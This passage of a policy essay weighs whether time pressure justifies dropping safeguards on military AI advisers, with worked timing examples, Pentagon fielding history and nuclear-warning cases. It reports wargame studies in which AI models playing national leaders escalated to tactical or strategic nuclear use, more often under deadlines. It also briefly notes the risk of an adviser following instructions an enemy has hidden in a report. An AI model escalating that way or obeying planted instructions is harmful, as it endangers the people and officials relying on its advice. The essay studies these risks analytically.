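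In practice, fielding has taken much longer than 30 days. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said other models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, cleared only for unclassified work, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) had reported that OpenAI expected to be ready in early July. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions "months of security testing".

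Security testing checks whether the software endangers the network that hosts it, but reveals little about whether the adviser mistranslates verbs. Kane and Chaudhry treat these as separate questions, and say a single authorisation takes 12 to 18 months. They cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which nobody reported a time under six months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it can take two years, by which time the model is out of date. His department is trying out AI agents to do some of the paperwork, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*.

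A safeguard delays the fielding of a model, as it delays a decision, only when it is on the critical path. If authorisation takes nine months and a 60-day evaluation runs alongside it, waiving the evaluation would save no time. If officials cut authorisation to 30 days, the same evaluation would delay fielding by 30 days. So as the department removes paperwork, evaluation will look more like the obstacle.

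Kane and Chaudhry still want to speed up the paperwork, using provisional security approvals with continuous monitoring. They insist that evaluation remain a separate check, but doubt that the Pentagon can staff it. Hegseth cut the operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025.

Evaluation can also start earlier. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a scheme for developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A 60-day evaluation that began 30 days before public release would end 30 days after release, which is Hegseth's deadline. But the scheme is voluntary and is about hacking ability, and a developer may limit what the government does with the model.

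Testers also need to do much of the work in an evaluation only once. If an adviser gets five of 100 past incidents wrong, its true error rate could be from about 2 to 11 per cent. To reliably tell a model that errs 5 per cent of the time from one that errs 2 per cent, testers need around 600 cases for each model. Software could probably run 600 cases in an afternoon. Marking the answers at ten minutes each would take 100 hours, or under three days for five people. Collecting the cases and agreeing on the right answers takes longest, but testers can reuse them for the next model, adding some new ones because the developer may have seen the old ones.

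The subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee would similarly require testing and "rapid revalidation" of AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. This would cover many AI advisers.

### A crisis in month one and a crisis in month six

Suppose a model comes out on 1 January and needs a 60-day evaluation. If the reef crisis happens in June, the duty officer has had the model for more than three months, and the evaluation adds no time to the minister's decision. If the crisis happens on 20 January, the officer has to use the old model. If the old model takes five minutes longer to produce the page, the minister's order goes out at minute 35 instead of minute 30. That still meets the deadline at minute 40, but a model eleven minutes slower would miss it.

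The June case is a little too comfortable, because developers keep releasing models. Let E be the days an evaluation takes and R the days between releases. When E is smaller than R,

share of the time without the newest model = E / R

If a new model is released every 120 days, a 60-day evaluation leaves the officer without the newest model half the time. A government that takes 18 months to evaluate each model is always four or five releases behind. A government with a permanent queue of new models always has one in its first month.

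Hegseth's side has its strongest argument here, because the older adviser may be slower and make more mistakes, and the rival may already have the newer one. Plumb and Horowitz, both former Pentagon officials, argue in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) that adoption will decide the military AI race with China. But they don't ask for weaker safeguards, and they call the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy". Their example is a command-and-control programme in which users worked directly with technologists and senior leaders. It reached a minimum working version in 18 months and deployed worldwide six months later.

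After Hegseth barred Claude in March 2026, staff went back to doing some data searches by hand in Excel, an official told Air Force Times (2026). A contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. This is good evidence that slow authorisation can take up working time, but weaker evidence about evaluation, because staff lost a model altogether instead of waiting for a better one, and the cause was a contract dispute. In late August a federal judge called the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to Vincent. Forces in the war with Iran reportedly went on using Claude.

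The department could have avoided much of the trouble with more preparation. Until early 2026, Claude was the only model authorised for classified settings, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon official describing the leadership's alarm at depending on one supplier "without another alternative". By May, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the department had cleared eight vendors for its most secret networks. Authorising a backup model takes months, so doing it in peacetime could save that time during a war.

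Is it ever better to skip the evaluation? Say the old model errs on 8 per cent of cases and the new one on 3 per cent, unless it has a serious hidden fault, in which case it errs on 40 per cent. If d is the chance of such a fault, the untested model is better on average when

3(1 − d) + 40d < 8

which holds when d is below about 13.5 per cent. So Hegseth would be right to field the model at once if fewer than about one in seven had a fault that bad.

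But staff with a ready set of cases could run a shorter test in a day. They would give the new model 30 cases and reject it if it got four or more wrong. A model with the 40 per cent fault would pass about once in 3,000 tries, and a good model would fail about once in 80. The test would miss narrower faults, such as poor performance in one dialect or a tendency to follow instructions that an enemy has hidden in a report. Testers need the longer evaluation to find those. A government could let the model draft routine cables after the one-day test and wait until day 60 to use it in the crisis room.

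### When users don't trust the model

The usual reply to the case for speed is that an untested system causes delays later. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators bypass systems they don't trust. Suppose that at the reef the new model produces its page at minute 0, the old one produces its page at minute 5, and a linguist needs two minutes to check each report. Tests have shown that both models perform poorly in only one language, and two of the eleven reports are in that language.

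| Adviser | What happens | Order goes out |
|---|---|---|
| New model, evaluated | Linguist checks two reports while the duty officer reads the page | minute 30 |
| Old model, evaluated | The same, five minutes later | minute 35 |
| New model, not evaluated | Officer won't call the minister until the linguist has checked all eleven | minute 47 |
| New model, not evaluated | Officer calls at once, and the minister waits for the linguist | minute 32 |
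| New model, not evaluated | Nobody checks | minute 30 |

In the third row, distrust adds 17 minutes and the order misses the window. The fourth row supports Hegseth's position, because the untested model is still three minutes faster than the old one, provided a linguist is on duty and the officer is willing to call before the check is finished. The last row is as fast as the first, but any error in the two weak reports goes straight to the minister.

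The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show which row is typical. One contractor told Air Force Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, which would make a careful officer check more, but nobody timed the checking. The best published accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024. In tests by the 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry say nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap has closed. Without a current figure, an officer has to guess whether to check every object, as they would if accuracy were still 60 per cent, or only a few, which might be safe at 99 per cent.

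Kane and Chaudhry expect properly funded testing to speed up adoption, because commanders field only systems that have passed a test they trust. That is plausible for cautious commanders, but adoption can also run well ahead of testing. More than two million people used GenAI.mil in one week in September (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

### Training that shortens a review

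Test results help only if the duty officer knows them. An officer who has practised with the AI adviser sends the linguist two reports to check instead of eleven, which cuts the checking time from 22 minutes to four.

Small time savings matter more when cases queue. In the earlier queueing example, with ten cases an hour and five minutes per review, the average case spent 30 minutes waiting or under review. If training cuts each review to four minutes, that average drops to 12 minutes. Trainees may get faster because they are more skilful or because they are less careful, so instructors should plant errors in the practice cases and count how many the trainees catch.

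Users lose some of this skill when the model changes. A source close to the software company Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that installing a replacement for Claude is quick, but users have learned by trial and error which of Claude's outputs need a second look. Lauren Kahn, whose studies of automation bias are discussed under human sign-off, worries that over-reliance could rise slightly during a changeover, because people will check for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

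Hegseth wants the newest model at every level, so users could face such a changeover every few months. Faster fielding could slow decisions or make them worse. A crisis staff could limit the harm by keeping the version it has rehearsed with and switching only after practising on the next one. It would sometimes be a few weeks behind the newest model, and would need the old version kept ready. The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggests that the department track "rollback time", how quickly it can return to an earlier version.

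Training everyone to that standard would take a lot of time. One hour for each of two million users is about a thousand working years. Most of them never brief a minister, and training only a crisis staff of sixty for two full days on each new model would take 120 working days per model. Trump's directive required a national security AI curriculum, covering what the models can and can't do, by early October 2026.

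### Rehearsing with the safeguards on

Exercises can replace the invented durations in earlier sections with measured ones. Staff could work through one crisis with the safeguards and a similar one without them. Half the teams would start with the safeguards and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Organisers would time every step and count the mistakes that reach the minister. They could also fill the log's disk, let a camera's credential expire, or have the linguist contradict the adviser at minute 19.

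An exercise like this would probably reveal delays that no single safeguard causes. For example, nobody may know who is allowed to waive the second review, or the linguist's password may have expired. An email can fix either problem beforehand, but in a crisis the minister would have to wait for the fix. Leaders also need to take part, because a minister who hasn't practised disregarding unverified video can't rely on a deputy who has.

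Rehearsals can cause false alarms. One began in November 1979 when a simulated attack appeared on live screens. Practice data therefore needs to be clearly labeled and kept on separate systems.

Under Hegseth's memorandum, exercises that fail to "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities" face a review of their resources. The memorandum has no similar rule for exercises that use an AI adviser without the checks on it.

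## Does the speed objection reach only a few safeguards?

The table below sorts the safeguards by when they take time and how much. An (m) marks a measured figure, and an (e) marks an estimate, often from a worked example. The last column contains only estimates. A safeguard counts as workable there if it takes no more than half the decision window, even when no other work can go on at the same time. This cutoff is arbitrary but allows a rough comparison.

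| Safeguard | Preparation | Delay to one decision | Effect on throughput | Shortest workable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Software and access rules: weeks (e) | Up to about 0.03 seconds (m) | Almost none while storage works (m) | Under a second |
| Provenance marking | Keys and software: months (e) | Milliseconds to sign (m); 10 seconds to read a label (e) | Slight (e) | 20 seconds |
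| Verifying every unmarked report | Little (e) | 54 minutes for nine reports (e) | Severe (e) | Nearly 2 hours |
| Second keystroke, or a second person who only confirms | Little (e) | Seconds (e) | 2 minutes over sixty reports (e) | Under 10 seconds |
| Five-second minimum | Little (e) | 5 seconds, by rule | 83 minutes per thousand targets (e) | 10 seconds |
| Careful review before sign-off | Training reviewers: days (e) | 0 to 8 minutes (e) | Caps each reviewer at about 12 cases an hour (e) | 16 minutes |
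| Outside permission | Agreeing contacts and exceptions: weeks (e) | Minutes to days (e) | Depends on the outsider | Hours or days |
| Second AI model | Testing the pair: days (e) | Seconds if the models agree (e) | Slight (e) | Under a minute |
| Human analysis channel | At least four staff per desk (e) | 0 to 18 minutes, plus 15 if the channels disagree (e) | One case at a time per team (e) | About an hour |
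| Second type of sensor | Years (e) | About 2 to 8 minutes in the alarms of 1979 and 1980 (m) | Officers coped with about 7 routine conferences a day (m) | 16 minutes |
| Appointed critic | Little (e) | 3 minutes (e) | Slight (e) | 6 minutes |
| Ban on AI launch decisions | None for crews (e) | None against present procedure (e) | None (e) | Any |
| Ban on AI in warning analysis | Replacing software: months (e) | About 2 minutes (e) | Fewer alarms handled (e) | 4 minutes |
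| Testing before use | A day to 60 days or more (e) | None (e) | None (e) | Any |
| Training and exercises | About two days per person for each model (e) | None, and may save minutes (e) | Raises it (e) | Any |

Most of the measured figures are for work that computers do, and the old missile alarms are the main exception. Nobody seems to have published good timings for careful review of AI advice in a crisis, so the evidence is weakest for the safeguards that probably cause the most delay.

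Relative figures can make the computer's work look slower than it is. Nakrani's protected log takes 93 times as long to write an entry as a plain list does, but still only 22 millionths of a second. Whether a check needs a network matters more. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reports that verifying a signed software package on one machine takes one to two milliseconds, while an existing tool that consults an online register adds roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds per package. If reports behaved like software packages, checking the eleven at the reef online, one after another, would take up to about five and a half seconds, which is still quick as long as the network is working.

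### The argument for a narrow objection

The claim that the speed objection reaches only a few safeguards runs like this:

1. Most safeguards do their work before a crisis, alongside other steps, or in fractions of a second.
2. Only careful review, reconciling two analysis channels and waiting for outside permission delay a decision by minutes.
3. Minutes matter only when the decision window is short.
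4. So the speed objection defeats few safeguards, and in few settings.

The safeguards in the table may be a convenient selection, so this section tests the claim on someone else's list. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover AI advisers and propose controls to fill the gap. Testing, protection against tampering, purchasing standards, legal review of the system and training all happen before a crisis. Keeping logs and the model's written reasoning takes computer time. Naming one accountable person for each engagement takes no time if that person is on duty.

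One exception is Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. If each review takes five minutes and the cycle has six stages, one target takes half an hour. A thousand targets would take 500 hours, or an eight-hour shift for about 63 people.

Their list fits the claim, with one slow control among many quick ones. But it also shows that the claim is incomplete, because reviewers can fall far behind even in a war that lasts for months and leaves plenty of time for any single target. Minutes matter when there is little time to decide or when many cases need the same reviewers.

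### Seven checks in thirty minutes

Safeguards that each add thirty seconds are easy to defend one at a time, but the delays can add up. Suppose the rival's second cutter is closer to the reef this time and the minister has thirty minutes. The duty officer reads the page in four minutes and needs ten more to reach the minister, who thinks for eight. Without safeguards, the order goes out at minute 22. Now suppose the government adds seven checks, with durations made up for this example.

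| Check | Delay if staff plan it well | Delay if they plan it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Software saves the log entry | 0.03 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| A second model reads the eleven reports before the page appears | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Officer compares the page with the reports (8 minutes) | None, because a colleague makes the call | 8 minutes |
| Linguist checks the recordings (12 minutes) | None, because she starts when the page is ready | 12 minutes, because nobody calls her until the minister is on the line |
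| Minister reads three labels | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Minister states the reason for the order | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Appointed critic speaks | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total | about 4 minutes | about 24 minutes |
| Order goes out | minute 26 | minute 46 |

The same seven checks finish before the deadline in one case and 16 minutes after it in the other. Logging adds almost no time to the total, because the software would have to save nearly 2,000 entries, waiting for the disk each time, to add one minute.

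Even the good plan leaves less than four minutes to spare. If the linguist contradicts the adviser and staff need 15 minutes to find out who is right, the order goes out at minute 41. The risk of a mishap also grows with the number of checks. Five of the seven depend on people, and if each has an independent 5 per cent chance of going badly wrong, through a forgotten password for example, then

chance that at least one goes wrong = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

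This objection is a sound reason to stop approving safeguards one at a time, but not a reason to remove any particular check. A government could limit the whole package to, say, five minutes on the critical path, and require anyone who proposes a new check to name an existing one to shorten. It could also set a deadline at which staff stop trying to reconcile the two readings and the minister chooses a response that would be tolerable whichever is correct. Both measures are easy to write down but would need rehearsal.

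### Cheap safeguards that depend on a slow one

In the spring of 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a mistaken intelligence report. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's account. An analyst at a special operations command had reported that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Officials looked harder at the report only when armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were in the air. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

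The story rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false". According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's account doesn't explain how officials discovered the error. The account also doesn't state how long the check took.

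A label such as "cargo identified with AI" would have taken seconds to write and read. It might have prompted someone to check the report days earlier, before any planes took off. But the label could not have stopped the boarding by itself, and neither could a log of the analyst's session. Somebody had to go back to the evidence. If a is the chance that a label leads someone to check, and c is the chance that the check finds the mistake, then

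chance that the label prevents the mistake = a × c

If a is 30 per cent and c is 80 per cent, the label prevents about a quarter of such mistakes. When nobody is available to check, c is zero, and even a perfect label prevents none of them.

Counting safeguards is therefore a poor way to judge how much harm the speed objection can do. Suppose a government accepts the objection and drops careful review, but keeps logging, labels, testing and the launch ban. It would be true that the objection "defeats few safeguards", but the minister could still act on the mistranslated verb.

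The dependence also helps, because the quick safeguards shorten the slow one. At the reef, test results and a label on each translation let the linguist check two reports instead of eleven. Software can also do some of the checking. Keating says that after the accidental strike on the Iranian girls' school, probably caused by outdated data, Palantir upgraded its targeting system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. A computer could do that quickly, but it would catch an outdated map only if the database held a newer one.

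After the crisis, a log can also help an investigator find the cause and prevent a repeat. But an analyst who uses a chatbot on a separate computer may leave no entry in the log.

Speed doesn't seem to have mattered much in the ship case. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 15 nautical miles in an hour, so unless it was about to reach a port, delaying the planes' takeoff by an hour for a check would probably have done little harm.

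### A minister's attention

The delay formula counts minutes on the critical path, so it shows no delay when an order goes out on time because the minister gave up thinking time to deal with the checks.

In the thirty-minute example, the labels, the stated reason and the critic take 3 minutes and 45 seconds. If the minister refuses to delay the order and fits these checks into the eight minutes set aside for thinking, they add no measured delay, but they leave only 4 minutes and 15 seconds for the decision.

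Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. Agahi cautions that more information does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Both warnings are about AI, but they apply equally to safeguards that add material to the screen. At half past two in the morning, a leader would have a lot to read on a page with four options, three labels, a minority answer, two explanations and a sensor table.

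The reply to the speed objection is that staff can do the work and show the minister only the result. The linguist listens for twelve minutes and gives the minister one sentence. Missile warning worked this way in 1979 and 1980, when officers settled thousands of alarms and passed very few to senior people. Some safeguards even save the minister's attention, because the minister doesn't have to weigh reports that staff have thrown out.

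A problem with this reply is that somebody has to decide which doubts are worth a minister's time, and that person then shapes the decision much as the AI adviser does. A duty officer who leaves out the linguist's "probably" makes the same kind of mistake as one who deletes it from the summary.

### Safeguards that people skip

A rule that is workable on paper may still fail because frightened officials abandon it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking that AI agents act only with signed permission, plans to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they give up on the confirmation, because oversight that operators bypass is "oversight in name only". Nobody seems to have comparable figures for ministers.

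A shorter check can stop more mistakes than a thorough one if officials are more likely to do it. If a full review catches 60 per cent of mistakes but officials skip it in 70 per cent of crises, it stops 18 per cent of mistakes overall. A two-minute check that catches 40 per cent, and that officials skip in only 10 per cent of crises, stops 36 per cent.

Pressure weakens some safeguards more than others. Staff have already done the testing and training by the time a crisis starts, and logging continues unless someone switches it off. Careful review is the easiest to abandon, because an officer can sign without reading the advice and the record will look the same as if they had read it. So officials who panic tend to drop the safeguards that the speed objection applies to, even if they have never heard the objection.

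Deciding on waivers beforehand helps, as the missile-warning manual does for the second keystroke. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a March 2026 debate between two teams of Harvard students. Both teams accepted that leaders may come under pressure to depart from a strategy as conditions change, and both thought guardrails could reinforce discipline without removing flexibility. That seems right for a waiver with a named approver and an expiry time, but a waiver for any "urgent" case would probably always be in use.

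### A rival who knows the procedure

If the rival knows that the minister waits whenever the two channels disagree, it has a reason to make them disagree. Staff might need a quarter of an hour to disprove a false radio call made at minute 15. If staff must verify every unsigned report, sending a flood of them would be an effective way to delay the decision.

A fixed stopping time limits the damage, but a rival can exploit a predictable response to disagreement. If the minister always sends a rescue vessel when staff can't agree, the rival can have a ship waiting for it. Governments can keep the stopping time and the fallback secret, or vary them between crises. Secrecy makes it harder for the public and legislators to judge the procedure, though a legislative committee could review the procedure in private.

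Removing the check would leave the government open to an easier trick. In the earlier example, the destroyer went out at minute 32 because of a forged video that nobody doubted. A rival needs only one good fake to provoke that response from a government that acts without checking, but to stall a government that does check, it has to keep inventing new reasons for doubt until the time to act runs out.

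### How many windows are short

The rest of the argument depends on short decision windows being uncommon. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* suggests they are becoming more common in nuclear matters. Russia's hypersonic weapons and its means of attacking satellites reduce the time between detecting a launch and having to respond. According to the article, people now have less time to verify an alert, consult and decide than at any point since the Cold War.

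AI advisers in general often work under less time pressure. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat". Planning and intelligence analysis usually allow hours or days. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further, saying that militaries are not spending their AI money on nuclear decisions.

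The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* seems to contradict this by saying that AI is already entering nuclear systems, but the two can be consistent. Software that guards a command network against hackers, a use Scharre and Depp mention, is part of a nuclear system but doesn't advise anyone to launch. The organisation wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These reviews happen in peacetime, so the speed objection doesn't apply to them.

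The speed objection therefore probably applies in only a few of the settings where governments use AI advice, but those include nuclear warning, so the danger may still be serious. A more defensible claim is that most safeguards barely delay a decision when taken one at a time, but that speed is a real concern for careful human work when time is short or there are many cases, and for combinations of checks that nobody has timed together. That careful human work may provide much of the protection.

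### Safeguards meant to cause delay

Some safeguards are meant to create delay, which the discussion so far has treated as a loss. A waiting period forbids action until a set time has passed, and mandatory consultation requires a leader to hear from named people before acting. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that bargaining in a crisis often requires leaders to slow a problem down so that calmer judgment can prevail.

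The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, puts the recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers at 43 hours. No rule required Kennedy to hold them, and a less patient president could have stopped after one. A consultation rule would require at least one meeting.

Waiting pays off only if something useful can happen in the meantime. Let p be the chance that the planned action is a mistake, r the chance that the delay reveals the mistake, H the harm the mistake would do, and L the loss from acting later. Waiting is better when

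p × r × H > L

If p is 10 per cent and r is 50 per cent, the harm from the mistake must be more than twenty times the loss from waiting. Boarding the Chinese ship would easily meet that condition, since one possible result was a fight between two nuclear powers. A missile crew with 90 seconds would not, because the loss from waiting, L, is the loss of whatever the missile hits. And r may be close to zero if the minister only rereads the same page while waiting, although some people do notice mistakes on a second reading.

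L also depends on what the rival does during the delay. An hour's pause at the reef might calm both sides, or it might give the rival time to bring up three more cutters.

Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, applies deliberate delay to the hardest case, a reported nuclear attack. Winnefeld, who once commanded NORAD, considers whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. Two of the four combinations are disasters that he thinks a better procedure could prevent. An unsure president may fail to answer a real attack or answer a false one with missiles that nobody can recall.

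Winnefeld's option, the cancellable "decide under attack" order, would delay the response by a few hours. He keeps the immediate launch for a president who is certain. He also wants enemies to know about the delayed option, since it deters them only if they expect a response even after killing the president. This is an exception to the worry about rivals who know the procedure, because a government can announce that a response will come and keep its timing secret.

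The five-second minimum for lethal force is a much shorter deliberate delay. Americans for Responsible Innovation concede that even this could give China or Russia a tempo advantage if their systems fire at machine speed. They also note that American systems already have delays from slow networks and limited computing power in the field. The comparison helps a little, but five seconds with the evidence on the screen might show the operator something new, which a network delay doesn't.

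### Speed and escalation in wargames

Most of the evidence that speed itself is dangerous comes from wargames. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports one in which the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also set their machines to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. The report concludes that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A fast machine could respond to a warning shot before anyone recognized it as a warning.

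That study was exploratory, covered conventional conflict, and is now six years old. It concerned machines that act, so it applies less to a minister who reads a page and then decides. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the wider fear of "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict at machine speed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the opposite possibility, that leaders who know the risks will use AI more cautiously, and calls the evidence nascent at best.

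A newer study, Payne (2026), has AI models in every role. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, nine with no explicit deadline and twelve with one. Payne scored the models' moves on a scale where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median of its highest moves was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of the open-ended games and in every deadline game. Claude's median was around 850 in both conditions, so a deadline did not raise every model's median.

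The deadline was a final turn, after which the game ended and the losing side stayed beaten. The models went through the same steps of reflection, forecasting and decision on every turn, so they had less future to play for rather than less time to think. The result therefore doesn't prove that haste causes escalation. Payne also warns that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

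League and Dawson (2026) ran a smaller experiment in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and got a different result. Their AI players set their own aims in a border crisis between two nuclear powers and repeatedly found ways out of it. Nuclear use began when the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson don't claim to know the cause, since they tested three versions of the game and ran each only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

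Neither game shows how a compulsory pause would affect a human leader, but they do suggest that testers could check before a crisis whether the wording of a deadline changes an AI's advice. Some models might recommend more aggressive action in response to a prompt with the wording "we lose the reef for good at minute 40" than to one with "the cutter arrives at minute 40".

### The case for tempo

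People who think speed decides conflicts would say that worry about escalation ignores the danger of falling behind. Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that differences in speed and in the ability to decide "will prove to be decisive". On this view, a fast side filters information, chooses the order of options and commits early, leaving its opponent with fewer and worse choices.

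Suppose two rivals keep responding to each other. One takes 20 minutes per decision, and the other takes 22 because of a two-minute check. After 220 minutes, the first has made eleven moves and the second ten, a small advantage that better decisions might outweigh. If the second side instead spends 15 extra minutes on careful review each time, it makes four moves in 140 minutes while its rival makes seven, a difference that could decide a battle.

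So the tempo argument is a strong objection to repeating a long review at every step of a fast exchange, but a weak one to a short check, and it hardly applies to a single decision on whether to start the exchange. Annett's short essay also includes no example of a battle or crisis that decision speed settled.

Her recommendations are milder than her premise suggests. She wants designers to build legal and policy limits into the system's goals, screens and thresholds, instead of relying on occasional outside review. Human control would vary by phase, with people deciding directly when a choice commits the country and supervising a faster machine in other phases. The table sorts safeguards similarly, with most running in software or beforehand and a few slow ones kept for the largest decisions. A person who steers a rival by shaping what it sees also has reason to fear the same treatment,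 and a government that acts at once on whatever it sees is the easiest to steer.

### Other ways to sort safeguards

Safeguards can be sorted by what they protect as well as by how much time they take. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) groups safeguards on military AI this way. Safeguards on integrity of command make sure that forces obey only genuine orders. Containment safeguards limit how much of the force one hacked or faulty part can reach. Safeguards on soundness of command check the order itself, for example by requiring more than one person to approve it or by letting subordinates refuse an illegal one.

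This division roughly matches the one by time. Software can authenticate an order almost instantly, and engineers can divide a network into separate parts in peacetime, but a second approver takes time. According to Torges, leaders also resist checks on their orders because such checks constrain them. Authentication and containment protect a commander's control, so commanders tend to want them.

An official who objects to a second approver on grounds of speed may be worried about delay or about being overruled, and it is hard to tell which. One way to test the objection is to see whether the official also opposes a log that takes a thirtieth of a second, since someone who does is probably not worried about speed.

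Sorting by whether the action can be reversed may be more useful for writing rules, because it shows whether the check has to happen before the action.

| | People can undo the action | People cannot undo the action |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Start the action and the check together | Check first |
| No time to check | Act, then cancel if the check fails | Approve in advance, make the action reversible, or give it up |

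The minister can send the destroyer toward the reef at minute 30 with orders to stop ten miles short, and let the linguist finish while it sails, so the check doesn't delay the departure. Americans for Responsible Innovation apply the same idea when they suggest longer pauses for actions that are harder to reverse. Winnefeld's proposal turns a nuclear order that nobody can recall into one that the president can cancel for several hours, which moves a nuclear response from the bottom right of the table to the left.

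Reversibility is a limited guide because the rival may act before a decision is reversed. The destroyer can turn around, but the rival may already have seen it leave port and fired on the supply boat. American planes could have flown home from the Chinese ship at any time before the boarding, provided nobody had shot at them. The amount of harm an action could do also matters, so advance approval can make sense for an interceptor even though a crew can't recall it after launch.

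The speed objection is hardest to answer in the bottom right cell. Advance approval usually works for a missile crew with 90 seconds. But if a president has one minute before submarine missiles reach the silos, the options are to trust the warning, to have arranged a delayed response beforehand, or to accept the loss of some land-based missiles.
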